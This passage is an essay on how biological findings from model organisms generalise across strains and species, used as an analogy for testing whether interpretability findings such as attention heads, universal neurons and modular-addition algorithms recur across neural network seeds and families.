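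One bacterium and two vertebrates are a small sample of life, but biologists also had a reason to expect the result. Ralph Hinegardner and Joseph Engelberg had argued in 1963 that a change to the code would probably be lethal, and Francis Crick developed the point in 1968 under the name "frozen accident". If a codon changes its meaning, every protein whose gene uses it changes at once. Once an early ancestor had a working code, its descendants would therefore be stuck with it. Experiments support the premise. According to *Genetic Code Evolution Reveals the Neutral Emergence of Mutational Robustness*, altering a transfer RNA so that it reads the wrong codon is routinely lethal.

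Biologists found the first exception to the standard genetic code in 1979, in human mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy from food. Mitochondria have a little DNA of their own, and they read UGA, normally a stop codon, as the amino acid tryptophan. Other vertebrates' mitochondria do the same, so the toad and the guinea pig studied in 1967 also had a second code. In 1985 biologists found exceptions in the main genome of ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, some of which read two of the three stop codons as glutamine.

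*A computational screen for alternative genetic codes in over 250,000 genomes* (2021) counts variant codes in more than 30 lineages. It notes that biologists found most of these by chance, and that some kinds are easier to notice than others. A reassigned stop codon shows up as an apparent stop in the middle of an essential gene, while a swap between two amino acids is much less conspicuous. The program used for the screen goes through a genome codon by codon and checks which amino acid related proteins usually have at the same positions. Among bacteria and archaea (another large group of cells without a nucleus), it found five new variants, all affecting codons for arginine.

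Exceptions to the standard bacterial code are still rare. Chaumeil, Hugenholtz and Parks (2026), in *gTranslate*, list 99.52% of 356,020 bacterial and archaeal genomes as using it. That figure is partly an assumption, because they assigned codes by classification and counted every genome outside the known exceptions as standard. Their own prediction program found that this method had assigned the wrong code to some bacteria in both the standard and nonstandard groups.

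Crick's argument also helps explain where the exceptions occur. Human mitochondrial DNA encodes only 13 proteins, so a new meaning for one codon disrupts far less there than in the main genome. A later hypothesis, codon capture, adds that a codon can safely change its meaning if it has first become very rare, for example because mutations in that lineage keep replacing the bases G and C. Shulgina and colleagues found some of their new variants, in the codons CGA and CGG, in genomes poor in G and C. This modestly supports the hypothesis, which was decades old by then. Crick's argument was too strict, however, because the yeast *Candida albicans* survives even though it reads one codon as serine about 97% of the time and as leucine the other 3%.

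### Morgan's generalisation from flies

In 1910 Morgan found a white-eyed male among his red-eyed flies, and crosses soon showed that the trait was inherited along with the X chromosome. By 1915 Morgan's group had a general theory that genes lie in a line along the chromosomes and that genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together. The theory also held that paired chromosomes sometimes exchange pieces, and that the further apart two genes are on a chromosome, the more often this exchange separates them.

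Levy and Currie report that Morgan's group applied these results to moths, pigeons, cats, silkworms, rabbits and several plants, but they found no text in which the group said in detail how far the results extended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead suggests that geneticists at first mainly compared *Drosophila melanogaster* with its close relatives, and that the fly became a model for other species only from the 1950s. These accounts could both be right, because Morgan's group generalised early about heredity, while biologists began using flies to study almost any process in other animals later.

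Evidence for the generalisation also came from organisms other than flies. Walter Sutton had matched the behaviour of grasshopper chromosomes to Mendel's rules in 1902, and British geneticists had seen traits inherited together in sweet peas by 1905. In 1931, Harriet Creighton and Barbara McClintock directly tested whether chromosomes exchange pieces, using maize plants in which one chromosome had a visible knob at one end and an extra piece at the other. When the genes between these marks separated, the marks usually separated too, which showed that the chromosomes had exchanged pieces. Curt Stern showed the same in flies that year.

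The fruit fly is a poor guide on one point, because males do not exchange pieces between paired chromosomes, whereas in most species both sexes do. In silkworms, females don't. Morgan knew by 1912 that his male flies lacked this exchange, and it did not undermine the theory. But a geneticist who had studied only male flies would have concluded that genes on the same chromosome never separate.

### Operons and interrupted genes

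*E. coli* makes the enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is available. Jacob and Monod explained how in 1961. The genes for these enzymes lie side by side, and the cell copies them into a single messenger RNA. When there is no lactose, a molecule called a repressor, later shown to be a protein, sits on the DNA beside the genes and blocks the copying. When lactose is present, a substance made from it binds to the repressor, which then comes off the DNA. A group of neighbouring genes that share a switch like this is called an *operon*.

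The operon model came from two lines of research. According to *The Operon as a Conundrum of Gene Dynamics and Biochemical Constraints*, Monod's group studied how *E. coli* uses lactose while Jacob and others studied viruses that lie dormant inside the bacterium, and at first the two systems seemed to have nothing in common. Finding similar genetic switches in both gave Jacob and Monod some reason to think that the mechanism was general, though both examples came from one bacterium. In 1961 they suggested that the same mechanism might explain why an embryo's cells become different despite having the same genes.

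Some embryologists took up the idea at once. C. H. Waddington opened a 1962 book with it and proposed chains in which one operon produces the repressor for the next. In *A discovery worthy of the Nobel Prize*, an interview recorded in 2004, Jacob recalls that people applied the model "to everything and anything", grew sick of it after four or five years, rejected it, and eventually came back to it. Jacob had a stake in the story, but *Genetic organization in higher organisms*, a 1966 paper, also reports "considerable disagreement" about whether the microbial model was relevant to higher organisms. In 1969 Roy Britten and Eric Davidson published a separate theory for higher cells, which Jacob thought had no experimental basis.

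People still describe the outcome in two ways. Lumen Learning's textbook *Gene Regulation* teaches that the genes of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants) are not organised into operons, apart from some similar clusters. *C. elegans* is a notable exception, with roughly 15% of its genes in groups that the cell copies together and then cuts apart. Comfort (2001), in *From controlling elements to transposons*, nevertheless calls the operon the "core theme" of gene regulation. The two descriptions concern different claims. Animals mostly do not group related genes under one switch. They do control genes with proteins that bind to DNA, as Jacob and Monod proposed for bacteria, although they often use many proteins at once and binding sites far from the gene.

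Bacteria also encouraged geneticists to think of a gene as one unbroken stretch of DNA. In 1964 Charles Yanofsky's group showed in *E. coli* that the order of mutations along a gene matches the order of the altered amino acids in the protein. The orders match in animals too, but this does not show that the coding parts of an animal gene are adjacent.

Bacterial genes are usually continuous stretches of DNA, but in 1977 groups led by Phillip Sharp and Richard Roberts found that genes read by human cells often aren't. Both groups were studying adenovirus, which infects human cells and relies on their machinery to read its genes. They let viral messenger RNA pair with the viral DNA, and under an electron microscope they saw loops of DNA sticking out where the RNA had nothing to pair with. The cell had copied the whole stretch into RNA, cut several parts, now called introns, out of the copy,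 and joined the rest. Other groups soon found introns in genes from rabbits, chickens and mice. Most human genes have several introns, which are usually much longer than the parts the cell keeps.

The assumption had lasted partly because biologists could not isolate individual animal genes until the 1970s, and partly because it was so natural that hardly anyone thought it needed testing. Studying a model organism with a nucleus might not have helped, since only about 5% of the genes in budding yeast contain introns.

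### Hox genes and bicoid

A fly's body is a row of segments, and *Hox genes* determine what each segment becomes. Some mutations in these genes replace one body part with another, such as antennae with legs. By 1984 geneticists had found that Hox genes share a short sequence, the homeobox, which encodes the part of the protein that binds to DNA.

Walter Gehring's group in Basel then used the fly sequence as a probe. Single strands of DNA stick to strands that match them, so a labelled piece of a fly gene can locate similar sequences in another species' DNA. The probe found matches in animals from earthworms to humans. A matching sequence does not prove that a gene does the same job, but further evidence followed. Hox genes lie in the same order along the chromosome in mice as in flies, and this order matches the head-to-tail order of the body parts they affect. In 2003 Deneen Wellik and Mario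 Capecchi disabled all three mouse genes of one Hox type, and the mice grew ribs on the vertebrae of the lower back, which normally have none. Geneticists have also moved Hox genes between species, with some success.

Hox genes occur in nearly all animals with a left and a right side, and jellyfish and corals have related genes. This discovery greatly surprised Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard's generation.

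The gene *bicoid* acts earlier, when the embryo establishes which end is the front. The mother fly deposits its messenger RNA at one end of the egg. The protein made there spreads towards the other end, becoming more dilute as it goes. Different concentrations switch on different genes. If the mother lacks a working copy of *bicoid*, the embryo develops no head or thorax. Wolfgang Driever and Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard described the gradient in 1988, and it became the standard example of how a cell can detect its position from the concentration of a substance.

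Biologists who looked for bicoid in other insects found it only in one large group of flies, which includes the fruit fly and the housefly. The flour beetle *Tribolium* has no bicoid, and other genes do much of what bicoid does in the fruit fly. In 1999 a comparison of sequences showed that bicoid is a heavily altered copy of a Hox gene. The principle of using gradients to establish position generalised much better than the gene, and embryos of many other animals rely on it.

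### RNA interference

In 1998 Andrew Fire, Craig Mello and colleagues reported that they could silence a gene in *C. elegans* by injecting double-stranded RNA with a matching sequence, an effect now called RNA interference. Double-stranded RNA worked far better than either strand alone, and a few molecules per cell were enough. Researchers had already seen genes in plants and fungi stop working after they added extra copies, though they didn't know why. This was an early sign that the effect was not limited to worms. Other groups soon used double-stranded RNA to silence genes in flies, plants and single-celled parasites.

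Silencing a gene with long double-stranded RNA, as was done in worms, failed in most mammalian cells. These cells respond to the long RNA as they would to a virus, by shutting down protein production in general, so an experimenter learns nothing about the gene. The solution came from experiments on extracts of fly cells, which had shown that the cell first cuts the long RNA into pieces of about 21 bases, and that these pieces do the silencing. In 2001 Thomas Tuschl's group put ready-made short pieces into cultured human cells and silenced the matching gene without causing the general shutdown.

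Mammals therefore have the same core mechanism as the worm, though a researcher who had tried only the worm's method would have concluded that they lacked it. Mammals do lack other parts of the worm's response. In *C. elegans*, the silencing spreads from cell to cell, and experimenters can start it by feeding the worms bacteria that make the RNA. Budding yeast, one of the most heavily studied organisms on the NIH list, has lost RNA interference altogether.

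### Scope in retrospect

The table separates the claims that people often combine, such as the two parts of the operon model.

| Finding | First organism | How biologists tested it elsewhere | Present scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared chemistry of energy | Bacteria, yeast | Comparing reactions in different cells, including muscle | All cells, with many variations |
| Genetic code | *E. coli* | Binding tests with toad and guinea pig, 1967; genome searches later | Nearly all life; variants in over 30 lineages, including mitochondria |
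| Genes in a line on chromosomes | Fruit fly | Crosses in many species; marked maize chromosomes, 1931 | Sexually reproducing species; in some, one sex does not exchange pieces |
| Proteins that bind DNA to control genes | *E. coli* | Isolating such proteins from other organisms | All cells |
| Related genes grouped under one switch | *E. coli* | Mapping and sequencing genes | Common in bacteria and archaea; unusual in animals, except some worms |
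| Genes as unbroken stretches | *E. coli* | Pairing messenger RNA with DNA, 1977 | The rule in bacteria and budding yeast; the exception in animals and plants |
| Hox genes | Fruit fly | DNA probes, 1984; disabled genes in mice | Nearly all animals with a left and a right side |
| Bicoid | Fruit fly | Searching other insects for the gene | One group of flies |
| RNA interference | *C. elegans* | Adding double-stranded RNA; short pieces in human cells, 2001 | Most eukaryotes, but not budding yeast |

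Levy and Currie's rule that more basic traits generalise further might predict the last column. The genetic code and the chemistry of energy fit the rule well, but several other cases don't. Bacteria were a misleading guide to the structure of genes, though few traits are more basic. Bicoid acts at the start of development and the fly's head depends on it, but most insects lack it. In the 1970s, the genes whose mutations can put legs on a fly's head would have looked peculiar to insects, but they turned out not to be.

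Part of the difficulty is that "basic" is vague. If it means "early in development" or "necessary for survival", bicoid is basic and the rule is wrong about it. If it means "shared by all organisms", the rule is true by definition and can't help predict which findings will hold elsewhere.

A better version would be to ask how much else would have to change if the mechanism changed. Changing the genetic code alters thousands of proteins at once, but any protein that switched on the right genes at the front of the egg could replace bicoid. This version also fits the exceptions to the genetic code. However, biologists need to know the alternatives to use it, and in 1988 nobody knew how beetle embryos form a head.

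Biologists seldom stated in advance a rule for which findings would hold in other organisms. Hinegardner and Engelberg did so for the genetic code, four years before the test with the toad and the guinea pig, and they were very nearly right. The microbiologists Roger Stanier and Cornelis van Niel came close to doing so for bacteria in general. In an essay that *The unseen world* dates to 1961, the same year as the operon model, they argued that cells with and without a nucleus perform much the same functions but differ in "the detailed organization of the cellular machinery". They had respiration and photosynthesis in mind, but the description also fits what biologists later learned about genes. Animals and bacteria both regulate their genes and translate them into proteins, but the genes are arranged differently. Jacob and Monod overestimated how widely the operon would apply, and most biologists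 underestimated how many findings from the fly would hold elsewhere. Four forecasts with mixed results are not enough to establish a rule.

Even the better version would apply only partly to neural networks. Descendants keep an ancestor's mechanisms because changing them is harmful. This reasoning could apply to fine-tuned networks, where a change to an early layer affects everything computed after it, but not to networks trained separately.

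### Remembered successes

The table can't be used to estimate a success rate, because its findings are famous and findings often become famous by applying widely. A result that turns out to apply only to flies usually stays in the specialist literature. Bicoid is an exception because it illustrated a general principle so well.

The way biologists test whether a finding holds in other species adds to the bias. A probe made from a fly gene can find only relatives of that gene, so it misses unrelated genes that do the same job. If the probe finds nothing, the experimenter often has little to publish. Exceptions can also go unnoticed for years when nobody searches for them systematically, as happened with the genetic code.

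Success also attracts more work to the same species. In *Science without laws*, Creager, Lunbeck and Wise describe model systems as self-reinforcing: the more biologists study one, the more firmly it becomes established, and the more it serves as a benchmark for work on other organisms. Textbooks then present the approach as settled. One, quoted by Levy and Currie, tells students that geneticists need not study the basic phenomena "over and over again for every species". That advice is reasonable for phenomena that geneticists have already compared across many species, but it is a much weaker reason for expecting the next finding from a fly to hold in other species.

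A reliable success rate would require a list of claims, each with a stated scope, written before anyone had tested them elsewhere. Biologists did not keep such a list, and Morgan's group, which had as good an opportunity as anyone, left the scope of its claims vague. Interpretability researchers could still make one, because the main circuits in their literature are only a few years old. Testing a claim on another network with public weights can take days, whereas biologists took six years after deciphering the first codon to test the genetic code in a toad.

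## Comparisons between strains of a species and between training runs of a network

Biologists can measure how often findings generalise within a species by repeating an experiment on two strains, or on the same strain in two laboratories, and counting how often the results agree. The famous findings from bacteria, flies and worms do not provide such a rate for broader generalisation. Interpretability researchers can similarly compare networks that share a design and training data and differ only in their seed, the random starting point of training. A finding should carry over to such cases more easily than to any others, so a geneticist whose result fails in a second strain of yeast has little reason to expect it in a plant.

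### Essential genes in yeast

An essential gene is one that an organism cannot live without. Geneticists drew up the standard list for budding yeast by deleting genes one at a time from the laboratory strain S288c. Dowell, Ryan and colleagues, in *Genotype to Phenotype* (2010), repeated the deletions in a second strain, Σ1278b. The two strains interbreed, and their genomes differ about as much as those of two people, so Dowell and colleagues expected few differences in which genes were essential.

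Researchers deleted about 5,100 genes and scored each colony as dead or alive. Both strains needed 894 of the genes, Σ1278b alone needed another 44, and S288c alone needed another 13. The S288c list was a good but imperfect guide to Σ1278b. It wrongly included 13 of its 907 genes and left out 44 of the 938 that Σ1278b needs.

Dowell and colleagues then crossed the strains to find out why 18 of the deletions killed Σ1278b but left S288c healthy. If one other gene made the difference, about half of the offspring with the deletion should survive, because each inherits that gene from one parent or the other. The survival rates implied at least two modifier genes in every case, and usually more. A later study of the same two strains, *Complex modifier landscape underlying genetic background effects*, confirmed that most cases involve several modifiers but found a few that seem to depend on only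 one.

When a single modifier gene decides whether a deletion is lethal, a geneticist can predict the result in a new strain by looking for that gene. The geneticist usually has to make the deletion and see what happens if many genes decide it together. *The modifiers that cause changes in gene essentiality* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports 39 genes that S288c needs but at least one of 18 natural strains does not, and it usually traces the difference to a single modifier. The 18 deletions that Dowell and colleagues followed were in genes that S288c can do without, which may partly explain why the results differ.

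Estimates of how often strains differ depend heavily on the method. According to van Schie and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Protocol for mapping gene essentiality changes in yeast*, the study of 18 strains tested about 800 genes, so roughly 5% varied. *Natural variants suppress mutations in hundreds of essential genes* (2021) gives a figure of 26% across only ten strains, but it used heat-sensitive versions of the genes rather than deletions. *Transposon insertional mutagenesis of diverse yeast strains suggests coordinated gene essentiality polymorphisms* suggests that a little remaining activity may have kept the cells alive in some of those strains. Its own estimate, from disrupting genes in 16 strains, is 3.5%. But it also reports an average of 136 differences between any two strains, counting in both directions, and describes the 57 that Dowell and colleagues found as unusually low.

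*Trait Variation in Yeast Is Defined by Population History* compares S288c, the standard yeast strain, with wild and industrial yeasts and calls it "a highly atypical representative of the species". Worm geneticists face a similar problem. In *Genetic Background and Gene Essentiality*, 45 of 175 *C. elegans* genes that biologists had classed as nonessential proved essential in at least one of three wild strains.

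### The same mice in different laboratories

Deleting a gene often has effects milder than death, and these vary more between strains. In 2016 Laura Sittig and colleagues crossed mice from 30 inbred strains with mice that had one disabled copy of either *Cacna1c*, a gene linked to psychiatric illness in people, or *Tcf7l2*, a gene linked to diabetes. Half of the offspring inherited the disabled copy, and the other half served as controls. The mutation's effect on behaviour depended on the strain, and some strains showed opposite effects. A laboratory that used only one strain, as most do, could have reported a repeatable result that did not hold for mice in general.

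Even the same strain can give different results in different laboratories. Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek, in *Genetics of Mouse Behavior* (1999), tested eight genetic types of mouse, including a knockout that lacked a serotonin receptor, in Albany, Edmonton and Portland. Each laboratory tested 128 mice on six behaviours, including activity in an open box, anxiety in a raised maze and preference for alcohol. The three laboratories used the same equipment, food, bedding and cage-cleaning days, and began testing at the same local time on the same morning, when the mice were 77 days old.

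The laboratories still got different results. The laboratory accounted for about 21% of the variation in how long a mouse spent on the open arms of the maze, the usual measure of anxiety, while genetic type accounted for only 8%. The knockout mice were more active in the maze than their controls in Portland, tended to be less active in Albany, and did not differ from them in Edmonton. Crabbe and colleagues could not identify the cause. One difference they had been unable to remove was that each laboratory had its own experimenter. The experimenter in Edmonton was so allergic to mice that he or she wore a respirator throughout.

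Other results were stable. Genotype accounted for 60% of the variation in distance travelled in the open box, and the laboratories agreed closely on which mice drank the most alcohol. Crabbe and colleagues concluded that very large differences between strains are robust, while smaller ones, which probably include the effects of most knockouts, may hold only in the laboratory that found them. Later work supports the conclusion about large differences. MacKay and Anholt (2007) describe a study by Wahlsten and colleagues in which differences between strains held up across laboratories and over decades, although interactions between strain and environment were common.

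### Whether standardisation makes results less reproducible

Hanno Würbel and colleagues have argued that stricter standardisation, the usual response to such variation, makes the problem worse. If an effect depends on conditions, holding them fixed gives a precise answer for one set of conditions, and another laboratory, whose conditions inevitably differ slightly, will get a different answer.

Richter, Garner and Würbel tested this idea in 2009 with published data on three mouse strains. The data came from three laboratories, two types of cage and three points in time, which made 18 versions of one experiment. According to Purdue University's *Mice and men should have more in common in clinical trials* (2009), the 18 versions produced nearly ten times as many false differences between strains as would be expected by chance. When the researchers drew the mice for each comparison from every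 environment, the excess disappeared.

A follow-up experiment in 2010 appeared to confirm the benefit of varying conditions, but critics later reanalysed the data and found no detectable difference. The original analysis had treated 36 measures of behaviour as independent, although many were strongly correlated because, for instance, a mouse exploring the edge of an arena cannot also be exploring the centre.

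In *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018) used 440 published animal studies of 13 treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer to simulate new studies. Their main example was cooling as a treatment for stroke in rodents. Across fifty studies, cooling reduced the volume of damaged brain by an average of 47.8%, which they took as the true effect. They then simulated experiments on 24 animals, either drawing all the data from one of the fifty studies or dividing the animals among several.

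A 95% confidence interval should contain the true effect 95% of the time, but it did so only 48% of the time with one laboratory. The figure rose to 73% with two laboratories, 83% with three, and 87% with four, although the total number of animals stayed the same. Using more animals in a single laboratory narrowed the interval, making it less likely to contain the true effect.

A simple formula shows why. Suppose that the effect of a treatment varies between laboratories with variance τ², and that individual animals add variance σ². If experimenters divide n animals equally among k laboratories, the variance of their estimate is roughly

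τ²/k + σ²/n

Using more animals shrinks only the second term. In a single laboratory the first term stays at τ², and the ordinary confidence interval does not account for it.

The simulations probably overstate how much the laboratory itself matters, because the original studies also differed in species, strain and procedure. With only 12 animals, the simulated studies missed a real effect more often when the animals were split among three laboratories (36% of the time) than when they were all in one (30%).

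Researchers also have to vary a factor that affects the results. In *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?*, von Kortzfleisch, Ambrée and colleagues (2022) ran the same comparison of two mouse strains in three laboratories. In one design a single person tested all the mice, and in the other three people shared the work. Earlier research had suggested that the experimenter was among the largest sources of variation, so the team expected the second design to give more consistent results across laboratories. It did not, and the experimenters differed from one another less than the laboratories did.

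### One rhythm from many circuits

The same intervention can produce different results in different strains or laboratories. Animals can also behave alike even though their mechanisms differ. The classic example is a small circuit of nerve cells that drives part of the stomach in lobsters and crabs. Its cells fire repeatedly in a fixed order, with much the same rhythm from one animal to the next.

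In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated the circuit with three model neurons and seven connections. They gave each neuron five or six versions, with different mixtures of ion channels, and each connection five or six strengths. They ran every combination, more than 20 million circuits. About a fifth produced bursts in the right order, and about 450,000, or 2%, also matched the timing that physiologists had recorded in lobsters. These last circuits differed greatly from one another. A given connection could be strong in one and weak in another, as long as other settings compensated.

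Real animals vary in a similar way. Measurements of ion channels in the same identifiable neuron differed two- to fourfold between crabs. Marder's group showed in 2002 that averaging can mislead, because a simulated neuron with the average settings of several similar neurons may behave like none of them, so a textbook value for a connection in the lobster's stomach may not describe any real lobster.

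Unusual conditions can expose these hidden differences. When experimenters warm the crab circuit, its rhythm speeds up similarly in every animal, but at very high temperatures it breaks down differently from one animal to the next. Damaging two networks, or giving them strange inputs, could likewise reveal differences that ordinary text does not.

### Five ways for two circuits to match

Prinz and colleagues found 450,000 simulated circuits that produce the same rhythm, though no two have identical settings. Whether they count as one circuit or many depends on which properties have to match. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, cites these simulations as evidence of how much biological circuits vary, and proposes five axes along which circuits in two networks might correspond.

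| Axis | What the two circuits share |
|---|---|
| Functional | Their parts do the same job |
| Developmental | They form at a similar point in training |
| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | Their parts connect to other parts in the same way |
| Configurational | They correspond to a similar region or shape in the space of weights or activations |

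Trott considers the functional axis the minimum, since circuits that do different jobs are not the same in any useful sense. The other axes make the claim that two circuits are the same more specific. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, match on four of the five axes. They do the same job in networks of many sizes, form at similar times, depend on an earlier head that records the previous token, and tend to appear at similar relative depths.

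Trott tested two of the axes by looking for heads that attend to the previous token. These are a favourable case because they are simple and useful to almost any language model. The networks came from Pythia, a family of language models released for research with copies saved during training. Trott used nine seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All 36 networks were trained on the same text.

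Trott gave each network sentences from ten English stories, at 16 points in its training. Suppose a sentence has n tokens, and A(i, j) is the share of its attention that a head gives to token j when it is processing token i. The head's score for the sentence is then

R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n−1)] / (n − 1)

which is the average share of attention that goes to the token just before. A score of 1 would mean that the head never looks anywhere else.

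The heads appeared at nearly the same time in every network, after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. Trott tracked the score of each network's strongest head through training. The curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between networks of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 between networks of different sizes. In larger networks the heads appeared slightly earlier, and their scores rose faster and reached a higher peak.

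The position of the strongest heads was less consistent. In the smallest networks, they were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across sizes, they tended somewhat to be in the middle layers, but Trott describes the overall agreement as relatively low.

The agreement in timing is real, but the correlations make it look stronger than it is. Any two curves that start low, rise once and then level off will be highly correlated. The networks were also trained on the same number of tokens per step, and their learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) rose on a similar schedule over roughly the first 1,400 steps, so the schedule may partly determine when the heads form. Larger networks may have higher peaks simply because they have more heads. The largest have 384 and the smallest have 24, and the highest of 384 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 24 even if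 the heads are no different in kind.

Trott also acknowledges that the study measured only where the heads attend. It did not ablate them or test what they contribute to the network's predictions. On the functional axis, which Trott considers the most basic, the study therefore shows only that the heads are good candidates.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

Other researchers have searched for matches without deciding in advance what to look for. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens in GPT-2 networks trained from five different seeds, then looked for neurons in different networks whose activations rose and fell together. Only 1% to 5% of neurons were "universal" in this sense. Many of these had a clear interpretation, such as responding to a particular word or to a token's position in the text.

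*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) follows up this work by studying when such neurons form and whether they matter. It uses five networks with the GPT-2 small architecture, saved at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training, and five million tokens of text.

A neuron's best match in another network can look good by luck, since there are tens of thousands of candidates. Both studies therefore subtract a baseline. They mix the neurons of each layer in the second network at random, find the best match among these mixtures, and compute

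excess correlation = (best correlation with a real neuron) − (best correlation with a random mixture)

If a neuron matches the mixtures as well as it matches real neurons, the networks may represent similar information, but they do not share that neuron. Nandan and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5.

By this standard, 4.7% of neurons were universal at the first point in training and 5.7% at the last. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one point were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. The percentage of universal neurons depends strongly on the threshold. At the last point, it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6. One network was compared with each of the other four in turn, so a neuron could count as universal after matching in just one of them.

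Nandan and colleagues then ablated the universal neurons by setting their output to zero. This changed the networks' predictions substantially, especially when the neurons were in the first layer, whereas ablating all the other neurons changed them very little. Taken literally, this would mean that the networks hardly need about 94% of their neurons. Such a remarkable result needs checking with other ablation methods before anyone concludes that the universal neurons largely determine the networks' predictions.

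Features are often spread over many neurons, so two networks could share a feature without having any single neuron in common. The low percentages therefore do not show that networks trained from different seeds learn mostly different things. The neurons that recur may be the minority that represent one feature each, which would make them the easiest to interpret and to match, but unrepresentative of the rest.

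### Clocks, pizzas and permutations

Researchers can compare mechanisms in more detail when a network is small enough for them to work out its whole algorithm. They often use modular addition, a task in which the network receives two numbers a and b and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. On a clock face, for example, p is 12, so four hours after ten is two.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer network does this for p = 113. The network places each number on a circle, with a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number. It then uses the rules of trigonometry to add the two angles. Each possible answer c gets a score proportional to

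cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is correct. On one circle the neighbouring answers score almost as well, so the network uses several values of k and adds up the scores. This became known as the "clock" algorithm.

Later that year Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described a different one, which they called the "pizza". Some networks do not add the angles. They average the two points on the circle, which gives a midpoint inside it. The horizontal coordinate of the midpoint is

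½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

and the vertical coordinate is the same with a sine in place of the last cosine. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on the same line through the centre, and the network can work out the answer from the line, like someone identifying a slice of pizza. The distance from the centre depends on a − b. If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and says almost nothing about the sum, and the network has to rely on other circles. The score for each answer becomes

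|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both algorithms give the right answer, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues instead checked whether a network's score for an answer depends on the difference between a and b, which it does only in the pizza. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock, and those with uniform attention tended to learn the pizza. Gradually changing the design from one to the other produced a fairly abrupt switch between algorithms. Some networks ran several versions of the algorithms in parallel.

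In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that clocks and pizzas are variants of one more abstract algorithm. They compared it to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number's remainders on division by several smaller numbers can be enough to identify it. In a network, each value of k narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and only the correct answer is in every set. This description covers networks with and without attention, and it explains why they need only a few values of k. To predict how confident a network would be when a and b are far apart, a researcher would still need to know which variant it had learned.

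Modular addition is the simplest of a family of tasks called group operations. A harder one is to combine two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects into a single reordering. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda concluded in 2023 that networks solve such tasks by representing each reordering as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. Every network used the same general method, but networks trained from different random seeds learned different sets of matrices, in different orders. Chughtai and colleagues took this as mixed evidence for universality.

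Dashiell Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained on the same task and described a different algorithm, which sorts the reorderings into subsets. In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues found both descriptions incomplete and combined elements of each into a third. They tested this third description by using it to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy. For 45% of the networks they trained, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, while the two earlier descriptions gave no useful guarantee.

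Some of the apparent variation between networks therefore came from differences in how researchers described them. Two groups had studied very similar networks and reported different mechanisms, and a stricter test showed that both had missed something. The networks had only a single hidden layer, and the task was one that mathematicians understand completely. Researchers who report that two large language models share a circuit, or that they don't, have much less to check their descriptions against.

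### What agreement between seeds cannot show

In the formula for the mouse experiments, seeds correspond to animals, and training conditions, such as the text, the network design, and the learning-rate schedule, correspond to laboratories. Training more seeds under the same conditions shrinks only the second term, σ²/n. Like testing more mice in one laboratory, this gives a more precise estimate of what those conditions produce, but it doesn't show whether other conditions would produce the same thing.

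A handful of seeds cannot show that a circuit is universal even among networks trained with the same recipe. Suppose a circuit appears in all nine seeds tested. If 28% of all possible seeds lacked it, nine in a row would still have it about 5% of the time, because 0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05. Nine out of nine is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with as many as 28% of seeds lacking the circuit. With five seeds, as in the studies of universal neurons, the figure is 45%.

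Agreement between seeds also does not reveal its cause. The previous-token heads in Pythia might form after two billion tokens because of the statistics of English, the design of the networks or the learning-rate schedule. These explanations predict different results for a network trained on computer code or on a different schedule, and only an experiment that changes one condition at a time can distinguish between them.

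Varying several conditions at once would be a more efficient way to find out how widely a circuit occurs. A researcher with twelve training runs would usually learn more from two seeds under each of six recipes than from twelve seeds under one. The choice of recipes needs care, because von Kortzfleisch and colleagues varied the factor that seemed most important and it made little difference. Simulations by Voelkl and colleagues also suggest that with very few runs per recipe, a researcher may miss a real but modest effect.

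Comparing seeds is most useful for ruling out claims that are too specific. A researcher who found the strongest previous-token head of one small Pythia network in layer 3 might have reported the layer as part of the mechanism. Checking a second seed could have corrected this with little effort, before anyone looked for the same head in layer 3 of a larger network.

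## Comparisons across distant species and across network families

Two networks that differ only in their random seed share their training text, design and schedule, and two strains of yeast share almost all their genes. Distant species have far less in common, and so do networks from different families. A family, such as Pythia, is a set of networks that one developer built to a common design. A mechanism that recurs across distant species or network families is unlikely to be a quirk of one strain or one training recipe. Distant comparisons can also show that two species produce the same trait in different ways, which no study of a single organism could show.

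### Developmental system drift

*Developmental system drift* occurs when a trait stays the same over evolutionary time while the mechanism that produces it changes. Robinson (2011) explains in *Different Paths, Same Structure* that a change in the pathway that builds a body part need not put the animal at a disadvantage if the part itself stays the same, because the animal deals with its environment as before. Nematode worms are well suited to studying drift. According to *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics*, they all have much the same simple body, yet their last common ancestor is older than the one humans share with lampreys.

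Robinson adds that few studies had documented drift by 2011, because a convincing case requires detailed molecular knowledge of both species. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how common drift is. Two of the most thoroughly studied cases involve yeast mating and the nematode egg-laying organ.

### Opposite switches in two yeasts

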